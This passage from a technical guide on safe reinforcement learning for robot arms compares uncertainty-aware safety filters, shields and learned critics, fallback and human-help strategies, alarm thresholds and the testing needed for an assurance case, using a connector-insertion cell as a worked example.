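3. It looks for the plan closest to the policy's command in which every set respects the limits, stays where the networks agree, and ends where a simple controller can keep the machine safe.

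The measure of agreement is the aleatoric variance divided by the total variance, averaged over the numbers that describe the state. It is close to 1 if the networks agree. Suppose random disturbances scatter the tool's position by 1 mm and the networks' predictions differ by 0.3 mm (both standard deviations). The ratio is 1/(1 + 0.09) = 0.92, which passes a threshold of 0.9. A disagreement of 0.5 mm gives 0.80 and fails. Because the measure is relative, the same 0.5 mm disagreement gives 0.94 and passes if the disturbances scatter the tool by 2 mm, so a less accurate model can pass on a noisier machine.

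In one dimension, the growth of the predicted set comes down to

r_{n+1} = |F|·r_n + w + e,

where r_n is the half-width after n steps, w the largest disturbance in one step, and F the factor by which an existing deviation grows or shrinks. The term e covers the error from treating curved dynamics as straight lines. With w = 2 mm, F = 1 and e = 0, the half-width after ten steps is 20 mm. If deviations grow by a tenth at each step, it is 32 mm. If a feedback controller shrinks them by a fifth at each step, it is only 9 mm, which is why UPSi's full formulation includes such a controller.

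Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that these sets contain every state the machine could reach. The proof assumes that, wherever the networks' predictions agree, their average is correct and the networks don't underestimate the random disturbances. It also requires bounds on how sharply the dynamics can change. The researchers checked the result with 100,000 simulations of a cart balancing a pole, using an accurate model and known bounds, and the trajectories stayed inside the predicted sets.

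The filter they then tested during training leaves out the feedback controller and the term e, and requires agreement only along the centre of each set. It also adds variances instead of the half-widths used in the proof, so the 20 mm in the example above shrinks to 6.3 mm. This relies on disturbances partly cancelling out, which would not happen if a cable dragged the arm steadily in one direction. The researchers acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantee.

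XMPSC, an earlier filter, also uses an ensemble but doesn't require its networks to agree. In a comparison with UPSi, each method was trained eight times on three simulated machines. Training with UPSi led to fewer violations than training with XMPSC, most clearly on the cart and the drone, and earned about as much reward as training without a filter. The table shows how often each filter failed to find a valid plan during training, along with UPSi's settings and computing time.

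| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers describing the state | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Share of the predicted distribution inside UPSi's set | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| UPSi's computing time per plan (seconds) | 0.04–0.10 | 0.27–1.68 | 10.0–25.8 |

The drone's 40 per cent setting is surprisingly low. Even with a perfect model, the drone's state would fall outside a set of that size more often than inside it. The drone can still fly safely, because leaving the set does not necessarily break a limit and the filter replans at every step. But the low violation count is then an experimental result, with little support from the theorem. The researchers chose the setting after trying several, and wider sets may have left the drone too little room to learn.

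If UPSi finds no new plan and the previous one runs out, it passes on the policy's command unfiltered. That is tolerable in a simulator, but an industrial arm should stop instead. Computing time is a more basic obstacle. Only the pendulum's plans were ready within the connector policy's 100 milliseconds, and a six-joint arm needs 12 numbers to describe its joint angles and speeds alone, as many as the drone.

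### Checking for a way back

A filter needs less computation if it doesn't search for a plan. The filter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) only checks whether a backup controller could still bring the machine back to safety. The backup is a simple linear controller, and engineers calculate in advance a region where it keeps the machine safe indefinitely.

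At each step, the shield checks what would happen if the policy's action were applied once and the backup then took over. Gaussian processes predict the resulting states as a series of ellipsoids, which widen with both disturbances and lack of data. If every ellipsoid stays within the limits and the last one lies inside the backup's region, the shield allows the policy's action. Otherwise, the backup acts immediately. Because the backup is linear, the shield can approximate the ellipsoids with formulas. This avoids sampling thousands of possible futures, which is slow when the events of interest are rare.

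The safety guarantee again relies on the union bound. With a tolerance of one in 10,000 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90 per cent. In the connector cell, the same tolerance over 150 steps would allow up to 1.5 per cent of insertions to become unsafe, or 43 per shift. The real number could be far lower, but the theorem guarantees only this upper limit.

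Goodall and Belardinelli derive the size of the ellipsoids from the one-dimensional normal distribution, so a tolerance of one in 10,000 gives 3.7 standard deviations. This is correct for one flat limit at one moment, but in four dimensions an ellipsoid of that size contains only 99.2 per cent of a normal distribution. A task with several limits, or a recovery that takes many steps, therefore seems to need larger ellipsoids than their formula gives.

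The researchers tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. They compared it with two methods of constrained training and with two older shields that received an exact, noise-free model of the machine. The table gives the average return at the end of training, followed by the probability of staying safe, for four of the tasks.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Older shield with exact model (DMPS) | Constrained policy optimisation | Lagrangian method |
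|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole at a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Car climbing a hill | 91.3 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Hardest obstacle course | 15.5 (100%) | 11.3 (100%) | 8.6 (92.4%) | 33.4 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

Although the Gaussian-process shield had to learn its model, it had no violations at the end of training in any of the ten tasks. It allowed some early in training, before the model was well calibrated. A plant that trains on real hardware would need other safeguards during that phase, such as the low speed and force limits that Stranghöner and colleagues used.

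The effect of caution on reward varied widely. In the hill task, the shielded policy earned more reward than any of the others. In the cart task with a target speed, constrained policy optimisation earned about five times as much reward as the shielded policy, but failed in 2 per cent of cases. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how serious a failure is. A plant manager might well accept it if failures meant bent pins, but not if they meant crushed fingers.

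### Treating the unknown as dangerous

In the third approach, the filter itself learns by trial and error, and leaving familiar territory counts as a failure. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train such a filter entirely inside a learned model, so its mistakes break nothing. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats a cycle:

1. Train an ensemble of seven networks on all the data collected so far.
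2. Train the filter in this model. It earns 1 point for each step in a safe and familiar state and loses 100 points if it leaves either the safe or the familiar region.
3. Train the policy behind the filter, both in the model and on the machine itself.
4. Add the new data and start again. The familiar region grows, so the next filter can permit more.

The filter limits the policy by drawing a boundary through the space of possible commands. For a cart that accepts a push between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), the filter might allow only pushes above 0.8 if the pole is falling to the right. Training penalizes more restrictive boundaries, so the filter learns to forbid no more than necessary. When Eisele and colleagues removed this penalty, the filter still prevented failures but the policy performed worse.

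With a discount factor of 0.99, the filter's value function ranges from −100, for certain failure at the next step, to 100, for no failure at all. A value of 50 implies an expected time of at least 138 steps before the machine fails or enters an unfamiliar state. This bound holds only if the value is exact, and a trained network only approximates it.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR ten times each on a simulated cart and a simulated two-legged walker. The cart had to reach a goal close to the end of its track without dropping the pole, and it failed at most once per training run. On both machines, failures during training were at least a hundred times rarer with Dyna-SAuR than with a Lagrangian method, an earlier learned filter, or no filter. However, the unfiltered method earned more reward on both.

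Those counts leave out the data the method needs before it starts. The cart needed 30,000 steps and the walker 4 million, which at ten steps a second would take 50 minutes and 111 hours. These steps were gathered without any safety limits and with a random action at every other step. The researchers gave the other methods an equivalent head start, so the comparison is fair, but a plant would have to count any damage done while gathering the data. The walker needed so many steps because its six joints can act in many combinations, as can those of a six-joint arm.

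In operation, the filter only evaluates a small network and finds the nearest permitted command, so it should run much faster than UPSi's planning. Most of the computation is in training. Each cycle needs a new filter, which took about 40 minutes to train for the cart and seven hours for the walker.

### Critics that are cautious only where it matters

A safety critic, which estimates the future cost of an action, can also account for uncertainty in its estimates. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to overestimate danger and derived an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure during training. Overestimating is sensible because early estimates are unreliable.

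Inflating cost estimates too much can stall learning. Suppose three pushes have true expected costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. A critic that overestimates all three might rate them 0.90, 0.91 and 0.95. The ranking is still correct, but the policy learns from the differences between the costs, and those have almost vanished. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a simulated driving task, where a conservative critic spread high costs over wide areas and blurred the edges of the real hazards.

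Their own critic adds caution in proportion to its uncertainty about each sample. With g for the gradient of the critic's output with respect to its parameters, the uncertainty is

u = gᵀ(Σ g_i g_iᵀ + δI)⁻¹g,

where the sum runs over the samples in the current training batch and δ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Roughly speaking, u is one divided by the number of samples that pull on the same parameters. A sample with a hundred similar ones in the batch has a u of about 0.01, and one that stands alone has a u of about 1. The weight on the extra caution is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above average. It is therefore about 0.01 for the familiar sample and up to 1.39 for the isolated one, or 140 times as much.

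The method also fills gaps in the data by creating artificial samples between the most uncertain cases and their nearest well-understood neighbours. These samples are guesses, and they could put the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the wrong place because contact is abrupt. A connector 1 mm above a housing does no harm, but one pressed against it may do a great deal.

Bethell and colleagues report about 40 per cent fewer violations with equal or higher reward, and an 83 per cent smaller error in the cost differences that guide the policy. In their introduction they write "up to 40%" fewer violations, so that figure is better read as the best case. A 40 per cent reduction would take a policy from 29 collisions per shift to about 17. Such a critic can make training less destructive, but the finished policy still needs a filter.

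### When margins stop the robot

Critics of uncertainty-aware filters object that the margins grow until the robot hardly moves. In Goodall and Belardinelli's tests, for example, the shield intervened at every step with a hopping robot, which collected the full reward for staying upright and none for hopping forward. The backup controller kept it safe by holding it in place. The researchers attribute this to the small region in which they could verify the backup, so a better uncertainty estimate alone would not have let the robot hop forward.

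However, a filter's intervention rate is a poor measure of lost work. UPSi changed between 81 and 100 per cent of the drone's commands in the final evaluations, yet the drone earned about as much reward as it did without the filter, because many of the corrections can be tiny. Output is a better measure for a factory. Suppose the connector cell's ten-second cycle includes two half-metre moves at 0.6 m/s. If the wider margin slows both to 0.2 m/s, the cycle takes 13.3 seconds and the shift produces 2,160 insertions instead of 2,880.

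The usual reply is that data collected safely will shrink the margins again, and in the same example this recovers 60 per cent of the loss. Reducing the distance error from 0.1 to 0.02 m raises the speed cap to 0.36 m/s and output to 2,592 insertions. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from the trolley's possible movement, which more data about the camera will not change.

Dyna-SAuR provides the best evidence for the reply. On the cart, the initial data lay far from the goal, but the familiar region grew from cycle to cycle until the policy could reach the goal. On the walker, progress was strong at first and then stagnated. Eisele and colleagues see their method as limited in its ability to expand the familiar region in machines with many joints.

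The filter also keeps the robot out of unfamiliar states, where it would need to collect data to make them familiar. The familiar region can therefore grow only through states that are already nearly familiar. This works for a cart that can roll a little further each time. A new type of connector housing may have no such intermediate steps, in which case an operator will have to supply the first examples by guiding the arm slowly under a low force limit.

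Position margins are unsuitable for the insertion itself. The clearance in Stranghöner and colleagues' task was 0.2 to 0.4 mm, while even the smallest predicted set in the earlier example had a half-width of more than 6 mm after ten steps. A filter that treated the housing walls as forbidden would therefore block every insertion. It is better to use an uncertainty-aware filter for the approach and a force limit for the contact.

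### When the uncertainty model is wrong

A margin protects only against errors that someone expected. In the trolley example, the camera might overestimate the distance by 0.15 m instead of 0.1 m while the trolley still rolls at 0.2 m/s. The filter would then let the measured distance shrink to 0.3 m before the arm retreats as fast as the trolley advances. The true distance would be 0.15 m, which is 5 cm inside the forbidden zone, and the filter's calculation would not show the violation.

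All the networks in an ensemble can make this kind of mistake together. If a technician fits the heavier gripper that lengthens the arm's braking distance, the joint angles and speeds look the same as before, so all the networks still predict the old braking distance. Their agreement ratio stays close to 1, so UPSi would treat the state as familiar and predict a narrow set in the wrong place. Dyna-SAuR's filter would make the same mistake until it retrained on new data.

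Eisele and colleagues compared five successive models of the cart with its true dynamics under unchanged conditions, using two grids of states. Every prediction in the region the filter treated as familiar had an error below 0.01, and the region where the model was accurate was considerably larger. The uncertainty estimate was therefore cautious, at least for single-step predictions on a machine with four state variables.

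The Gaussian-process shield's guarantee depends on two probabilities. The first is the chance of a safety violation during an episode even when the model is well calibrated. The second, δ, is the chance that the model is not well calibrated. If these are 2 and 5 per cent, including δ lowers the guaranteed probability of safety from 98 to 93 per cent. A chance violation affects a single episode, whereas a badly calibrated model can affect every insertion until someone notices.

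The proofs are still somewhat useful when their assumptions are in doubt, because engineers can use them to decide what to monitor. If the arm's next position repeatedly falls outside the predicted set, at least one assumption is false, and the filter should return to a fixed, more cautious bound. This check detects a wrong prediction one step late, so the fixed bound has to leave enough room to brake.

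These assumptions will be harder to meet on real machines. UPSi, the Gaussian-process shield, Dyna-SAuR and Bethell and colleagues' critic were tested only in simulation, and the three filters used at most 17 numbers to describe the state. A connector policy receives camera images. A filter that used them would need a model to predict how a compressed version of the image will change, and would have to recognise an imminent collision in that version. Both the prediction and the recognition would add errors that the margin must cover.

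A builder can limit the consequences of a wrong uncertainty estimate by using different margins for different kinds of harm. Where a filter helps to protect people, it should use a fixed worst-case bound, which the estimate may widen but never narrow. This gives up the speed gained from a narrower margin, but it prevents an overconfident model from making the arm more dangerous to workers. Around fixtures and parts, the estimate can also narrow the margin, because an error there bends a pin or damages a gripper and provides data for the next model.

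## Using uncertainty to slow down, stop or ask for help

When an uncertainty estimate crosses a limit, the system can slow or stop the arm, hand control to another program, or ask a person for help. This kind of switch is easier to build than a filter with adaptive margins, which changes the robot's movement a little at every step, but it is only as safe as the behaviour the system switches to.

### The switching rule

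For an ensemble of critics, Eilers and colleagues write the rule as

π_σ(s) = argmax_a Q̄(s, a) if Var[Q(s, a)] < σ², and π_backup(s) otherwise.

The robot takes the action with the highest average value if the standard deviation of the critics' estimates for that action is within a limit σ, which the engineer chooses. Otherwise it follows the fallback. In the earlier example with five critics, the standard deviation was 0.014 for a familiar push and 0.26 for a rare connector. With σ set to 0.1, the policy would insert the familiar connector and the fallback would take over for the rare one. If the estimator counts votes, as in the grid world, the inequality is reversed, because a low variance in the vote counts means disagreement.

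### When each response is safe

| Response | Safe if | Unsafe or useless if |
|---|---|---|
| Slower motion | Lower speed reduces the harm | The arm is already pressing on something |
| Conventional controller | It can take over from the current state, using inputs it can trust | The same dirty lens misleads both controllers |
| Retreat | The way back is clear and the part comes free | Someone has stepped behind the arm |
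| Stop | The robot presses on nothing, supports no unstable load and blocks nobody | The robot is a vehicle in a busy lane |
| Human operator | The robot can wait safely until the person reacts | Harm would come within seconds |

Slowing down softens an impact and leaves more time to react, but it doesn't limit how hard the arm can push. Some tasks also need a certain speed. In *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026), a robot folding a shirt had to move the sleeves at a very specific speed to keep them from slipping.

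IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop: cutting the power at once (category 0), braking under control and then cutting the power (category 1), and braking but keeping the power on (category 2). *Physical AI* (2026) notes that emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1, although removing power may release a load. After any of the three, an arm that was pressing a connector into a housing may keep pressing, because the motors or brakes hold it in position. The fallback should first relax the force and then lift the connector out the way it came.

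A warehouse vehicle that stops in a lane can cause a collision behind it or block an escape route. Rolling slowly to the next bay may be safer if certified sensors still monitor the path. A vehicle with an unstable load also needs time to brake gently. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) argues that a robot can avoid both a collision and a spill only if it begins the gentler stop earlier.

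*Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes two alternatives to freezing when an arm is in contact with a person. The arm can back away along the direction of the contact force without turning the tool, so that a held object doesn't tilt. Alternatively, the motors can support only the arm's own weight, which releases a trapped hand. The arm would then sink if it carried a part whose weight the software had not accounted for.

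A walking robot may have to learn how to stop. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), a learned stopping policy brought a simulated humanoid to a stable stand from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting states, and failed from about one in 28.

The builder should therefore choose a fallback for each phase of the cycle. Gill-Lakhowal calls these fallbacks approved exit states and recommends documenting how quickly the withdrawal of permission reaches the actuators. A robot that has reached a safe state may still be unable to continue its task. For example, if the arm stops with a bent connector in its gripper, nobody is in danger, but the pins will still be bent after the software restarts.

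Sometimes the robot can reduce the uncertainty on its own. In *Poke and Strike* (2025), a robot first explores an object to estimate its physical properties. It switches to the task only when the uncertainty falls below a level typical of successful trials. The connector arm could take a second picture from another angle before giving up.

### Choosing the limit

Engineers set the limit using held-out data, meaning runs not used to train the policy or the estimator. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) takes the highest score in each successful run and sets the limit at the 90th percentile of those maxima. About one successful run in ten then raises a false alarm. This rate applies to the whole run, however many decisions it contains, because the method uses the maximum.

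*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a study of learned control in power grids, limits missed failures instead. The researchers compare the learned policy with a reference policy on held-out states to find critical ones, such as those where the learned policy violates the network's limits more than the reference policy does. They then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of the critical states falls below it. If that share is 5 per cent, a conventional optimiser takes over in about 95 of 100 critical states.

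Both limits are worth calculating because they may conflict. If the builder of the connector cell finds that an acceptable false-alarm rate requires a limit above 0.3, but catching enough failures requires one below 0.2, no setting will meet both requirements. The cell then needs a better detector or a less disruptive response to alarms.

### Preventing rapid switching

If the score hovers around the limit, control can pass back and forth several times a second. Using two limits helps prevent this, as with the distance thresholds described earlier. The fallback might take over at 0.10 and hand back control only after the score has stayed below 0.06 for a second.

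The system can also ignore brief spikes in uncertainty. In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble to control an arm that handles laboratory glassware. They set a limit for each of seven action components at a percentile of the variances from successful runs. A component counted as uncertain if its variance exceeded its limit at least eight times in a window of nine or ten steps. The fallback took over only if more than two components were uncertain.

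Requiring eight spikes instead of one raised the detector's F1 score from 0.67 in all three tasks to between 0.87 and 0.91. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. A detector that raised an alarm in every run would also score 0.67 if half the runs were failures.

Even with two separate limits, the system can still oscillate slowly. The fallback may lift the connector away from a strange housing, the score then drops, and the policy returns to the same housing. A builder can prevent this by keeping the fallback active until the next part or by ending the attempt after a second alarm. After a stop that protects people, the system should wait for a person. The humanoid in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) stands still until an operator acknowledges the stop.

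### Checking that the alarm comes early enough

An alarm prevents harm only if

detection time + stopping time < time to harm.

All three start when the dangerous situation arises. Detection time includes the camera's delay, the computation and any wait for repeated spikes. Stopping time includes whatever the fallback has to do, such as relaxing the force.

Suppose the arm is lowering a connector towards the wrong housing at 20 mm/s and is 10 mm above it, so the pins will touch in 0.5 seconds. The camera and computer take 0.1 seconds, and braking from this low speed takes another 0.1. If the rule requires two high scores in a row at ten decisions a second, waiting for the second score adds 0.1 seconds, and the arm stops in time after a total of 0.3 seconds. A rule that requires eight high scores adds at least 0.7 seconds, which brings the total to at least 0.9, and the pins bend. At the 50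 decisions a second that Jones and colleagues used, the same eight scores would add only 0.14 seconds.

Halving the approach speed doubles the time to contact to 1 second, so even the slow rule would work, though only barely. This assumes the housing already looks strange from 10 mm away. If the only sign of trouble is the force when the pins touch, any alarm comes too late and a force limit has to provide the protection.

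Published average detection times can be misleading because they usually include only the failures that the detector caught. A detector can also achieve a short average by raising an alarm immediately in every run, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* warns. A builder should instead count each late alarm as a missed failure. If a detector catches 95 per cent of failures but a fifth of those alarms come too late, its useful detection rate is 76 per cent.

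### Sixty alarms per shift

Even a detector far better than Schneider and colleagues' would raise mostly false alarms in a cell where novel parts are rare. This would happen, for example, if 0.1 per cent of the connector cell's 2,880 cycles per shift were novel and the detector caught 95 per cent of them, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per cycle.

| | Cycles per shift | Alarms per shift |
|---|---|---|
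| Novel | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Familiar | 2,877.1 | 57.5 |

Only about one alarm in 22 is real. If an operator spends two minutes on each alarm, the false alarms alone take up almost two hours of an eight-hour shift. The cell sits idle during each alarm, so it finishes about 2,300 insertions instead of 2,880.

The detector causes about 44 minutes of waiting for each real case it catches. This is worthwhile if an undetected novel part would damage an expensive tool, but not if it would bend a few pins. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would reduce false alarms to about three per shift, roughly as many as the real ones. Setting the detector's limit for that rate takes at least 999 successful runs, which the cell can record in under three hours. But the detector would catch fewer novel cycles at this higher limit. The size of the drop depends on how well its scores separate novel from familiar cycles.

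There would be far more false alarms if the 2 per cent applied to each decision. At ten decisions a second, a ten-second cycle has 100 decisions and a shift has 288,000, so a shift would produce 5,760 false alarms. If the errors were independent, 87 per cent of familiar cycles would contain at least one, and reducing that to 2 per cent would require a rate of about one in 5,000 decisions. Real errors come in clusters, so fewer cycles would have an alarm. Engineers can avoid guessing the effect of clustering by basing the limit on the highest score in each run, as Römer and colleagues did for their simplest guarantee.

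Requiring two high scores in a row helps, but if errors are independent and occur in 5 per cent of decisions, about 21 per cent of 100-decision cycles would still contain such a pair.

### Switching to a conventional controller or a corrective movement

Jones and colleagues' fallback was a rule-based program that could do each task alone, but more slowly. They tested the combination in simulation, with three batches of 100 attempts per setting. The table gives success rates in per cent for an ensemble of ten networks. A limit at a lower percentile makes the system switch more readily.

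| Task | No switching | Limit at 99th percentile | 95th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a vial | 93.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 96.3 |
| Moving it to another instrument | 69.0 | 86.4 | 97.0 | 96.3 |
| Inserting it into a rack | 55.0 | 58.0 | 62.7 | 67.3 |

The policy was already good at lifting, so frequent switching helped little. For insertion, where the policy often failed, the setting that switched most readily worked best. The results don't include the rule-based program alone, so it is unclear whether the cell would do better without the policy. Jones and colleagues also ran the system on a real arm but did not report a success rate.

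The researchers measured safety separately from task success, counting a violation whenever the robot dropped an object or tilted it by more than 45 degrees. Switching to the fallback did not reduce violations during insertion, where they still occurred in at least 22.7 per cent of attempts. Some vials toppled out of the rack before the fallback could act. Others sat slightly wrong in the rack without raising the variance enough to trigger a switch. In the lifting task, the switch sometimes came at a bad moment and the fallback tipped the object over.

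The policies in that study were trained by imitation learning, as were most of those in *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a much smaller intervention. The policy proposes two movements from the same input, and the system intervenes if they differ by more than the 95th percentile of the training data at two decisions in a row. It discards the queued movements, finds the most similar moment in a successful demonstration, and makes one corrective movement towards it. The policy then resumes with a new image.

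On a simulated benchmark with 10,030 cases, this raised the success rates of three general robot models from 49.3 to 58.0 per cent, from 70.0 to 73.7, and from 80.2 to 84.6. Chen and colleagues also report gains in four real tasks. The improvement depended on what caused the difficulty. The best model's success rate rose from 61.0 to 82.4 per cent when the arm started in an unusual position, but fell from 98.0 to 97.8 under unusual lighting. Moving towards a demonstrated position directly corrects a wrong starting pose, but it can't do much about a misleading image.

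A system can also consult a larger model before interrupting a person. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a simulated arm's policy called the large model Astra in 61 of 200 episodes. Astra returned control immediately in 48 of them and acted in the other 13. Successful episodes rose from 191 to 195, which could be chance. If each call had gone to a person instead, the person would have been interrupted about 15 times for each additional success.

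### Requests for human help

An operator can watch a robot and step in when they think it necessary, but *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that this requires constant attention and the ability to predict what the robot will do next. If the robot can request help, the operator no longer has to do this, provided the robot's requests are warranted.

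Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested this with 20 people and a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor site. Participants also had to check objects that the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time. Each did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule, and one with alerts from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new in 10 seconds. The learned policy was trained on recorded missions, from which it also learned to predict whether the robot would make progress alone and whether help would improve matters.

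| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Multiplying the averages gives about eight useful and nine useless alerts per session with the fixed rule, and about seven useful and four useless with the learned policy. The learned policy therefore helped mainly by sending fewer useless alerts. The differences in alert numbers and alert success were only just statistically significant. Neither method used an uncertainty estimate, but high uncertainty is likewise a poor reason to call an operator who can't do anything about it.

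Uncertainty can also determine what kind of help the robot requests. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), one model predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, and a second model judges which of them match the instruction. Conformal prediction turns the second model's answers into a set of plausible options. If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a question, such as whether the person meant the left or the right hole. If the only remaining option is "none of the above", it requests a correction by hand, which is then used as training data. In the connector cell, a worker could answer such a question on a screen in a few seconds without opening the gate.

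Studies measure the burden on people differently. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the average share of steps during which an intervention is active, and includes stops as well as requests for help. *UniIntervene++* (2026) counts only the steps that a person controls. The choice of measure can greatly affect how large the burden appears. In the example with 60 alarms, the connector cell raises an alarm in 2 per cent of its cycles but spends 20 per cent of its time waiting for the operator.

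### Dismissed alarms and graded responses

An operator who finds nothing wrong 21 times out of 22 will probably start to press the reset button without looking. If the operator dismisses half the alarms this way, a detector that catches 95 per cent of novel cycles protects against fewer than half of them. The ten-minute sessions in Jiang and colleagues' study were too short to show this habit, but they did show that people may not notice how good their alerts are. Participants rated the usefulness of both kinds of alert almost equally, and their trust in the robot did not differ significantly. A plant should therefore measure the quality of its alarms instead of relying on complaints.

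A common view is that most alarms don't need a person. *FreeSpeed* (2026) runs a robot faster while its successive movements agree in direction and slows it towards its original speed as they become inconsistent. In four real tasks, the average success rate was 94.0 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent for the unmodified policy. In *Realtime-VLA V2*, operators had to intervene much more often at high speed, but mostly at one stage of the task. Slowing down only at that stage would avoid many interventions.

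A builder could program the connector cell to respond in steps. At the first alarm, the arm halves its speed for the rest of the cycle, which adds ten seconds. If the uncertainty stays high, the arm lifts the connector out, puts it in a reject tray and picks up the next one, which takes another ten seconds. Even if all 60 alarms led to both steps, the total delay would be 20 minutes instead of two hours, and a worker could inspect the tray at the end of the shift.

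The operator would then get a call only after three rejected parts in a row. If false alarms were independent, they would cause a call about once in 43 shifts, whereas a new supplier's housings would usually cause one within the first few cycles. If false alarms clustered, needless calls would be more frequent, but the clusters would also indicate a problem worth fixing, such as a dirty lens.

Graded responses also have drawbacks. Inserting a part into the wrong housing is an error at any speed, so slowing down helps only if it reduces the damage or gives the system time to find out more. Slowdowns are also easier to miss than stops. If the gripper wears and the arm slows down a little more often each week, nobody may notice until parts start to fail. The system should therefore log every slowdown and report the trend.

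None of these steps should replace the stop that protects people. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a robot with an additional obstacle stop based on a laser scanner, but leaves that stop out of the safety argument because its reliability had not been established. An uncertainty alarm should be treated the same way. It may stop the arm early, but it must never delay the certified stop.

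## Testing the system and writing the assurance case

Once the connector cell has a policy, filters, an uncertainty estimate and a certified stop, its builder has to convince somebody else that the combination is safe enough. Tests can quickly show that the cell performs well in production, but they can't show on their own that dangerous failures are as rare as machine safety requires.

### Three million hours without a failure

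Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. It then runs for N hours without a failure with probability e^(−λN). If a test ends without a failure, engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every rate for which that probability is below 5 per cent. The highest rate left is

λ = ln 20 / N ≈ 3/N.

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system could therefore still fail as often as once every 333 hours or so. Performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million failure-free hours, or about 340 years with one robot running day and night. A hundred robots would need more than three years. A single failure during the test raises the total to about 4.7 million hours.

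The same rule makes it practical to test production claims. To show a success rate of at least 99.9 per cent, the connector cell must complete 3,000 insertions in a row without a failure, which takes just over one shift.

The rule also assumes that the test conditions match the later ones, that nobody changes the system, and that someone notices every failure. Retraining changes the system, so the count restarts from zero. An injury count would miss an arm that swings through the refill area while the cell is empty, so engineers should count dangerous movements instead.

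Simulation can supply the hours. A thousand simulated arms running at ten times real speed would complete three million hours in less than two weeks. But the resulting bound applies only to the simulated arm. If the simulator leaves out the cable that sometimes snags on the gripper, the test will contain no snagged cables, however long it runs.

### Scenario tests and searches for failures

Most random tests are ordinary insertions. In scenario testing, engineers instead list the conditions in the operating domain and deliberately test the difficult ones. With four connector types, three light levels, three degrees of gripper wear, five starting offsets and two tray positions, the connector cell has 360 combinations. Ten insertions of each take ten hours. This finds major weaknesses, but ten successes in one combination rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent there. The method also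 misses conditions that nobody thought to list, such as condensation on the lens.

A search program can look for failures in simulation by changing the scenario to make the policy do worse. For example, it can keep the starting offsets that produced the highest contact forces and try small variations of them. This usually finds failures much faster than random sampling, but the share of searched scenarios that end in failure is not the failure rate in the plant. If dim light occurs in 1 per cent of real cycles and the search used it in 50 per cent, each failure in dim light should count as only one fiftieth of a failure. Engineers can make this correction only if they know how common dim light is in the plant. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed the scenarios that cause them.

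### Model checking and probabilistic bounds

Model checking covers every state of a model instead of a sample. Engineers state a property, such as "the policy never has control while the gate is open", and a program checks whether any sequence of events in the model violates it.

This works well for the conventional software around a policy. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses templates to turn written requirements into formal properties, then checks them with model checking and theorem proving. Its tools add the results to the assurance case automatically. The models are written in RoboChart, a language for describing robot software. The connector cell's builder could use such a method for the program that sequences approach, insertion and retreat, but would still have to show that the running code matches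 the model.

A model of the learned part also needs the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and nobody knows these for contact between plastic parts. One alternative is to run the policy many times and calculate a bound on how often it breaks a safety limit. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) combines such a bound with a search for informative scenarios. The method compresses images of a simulated machine with an autoencoder and draws two boundaries among the compressed states, one around a cautious estimate of the safe region and one around a generous estimate. Training then continues from starting positions that lead to the states between the boundaries, where safety is in doubt.

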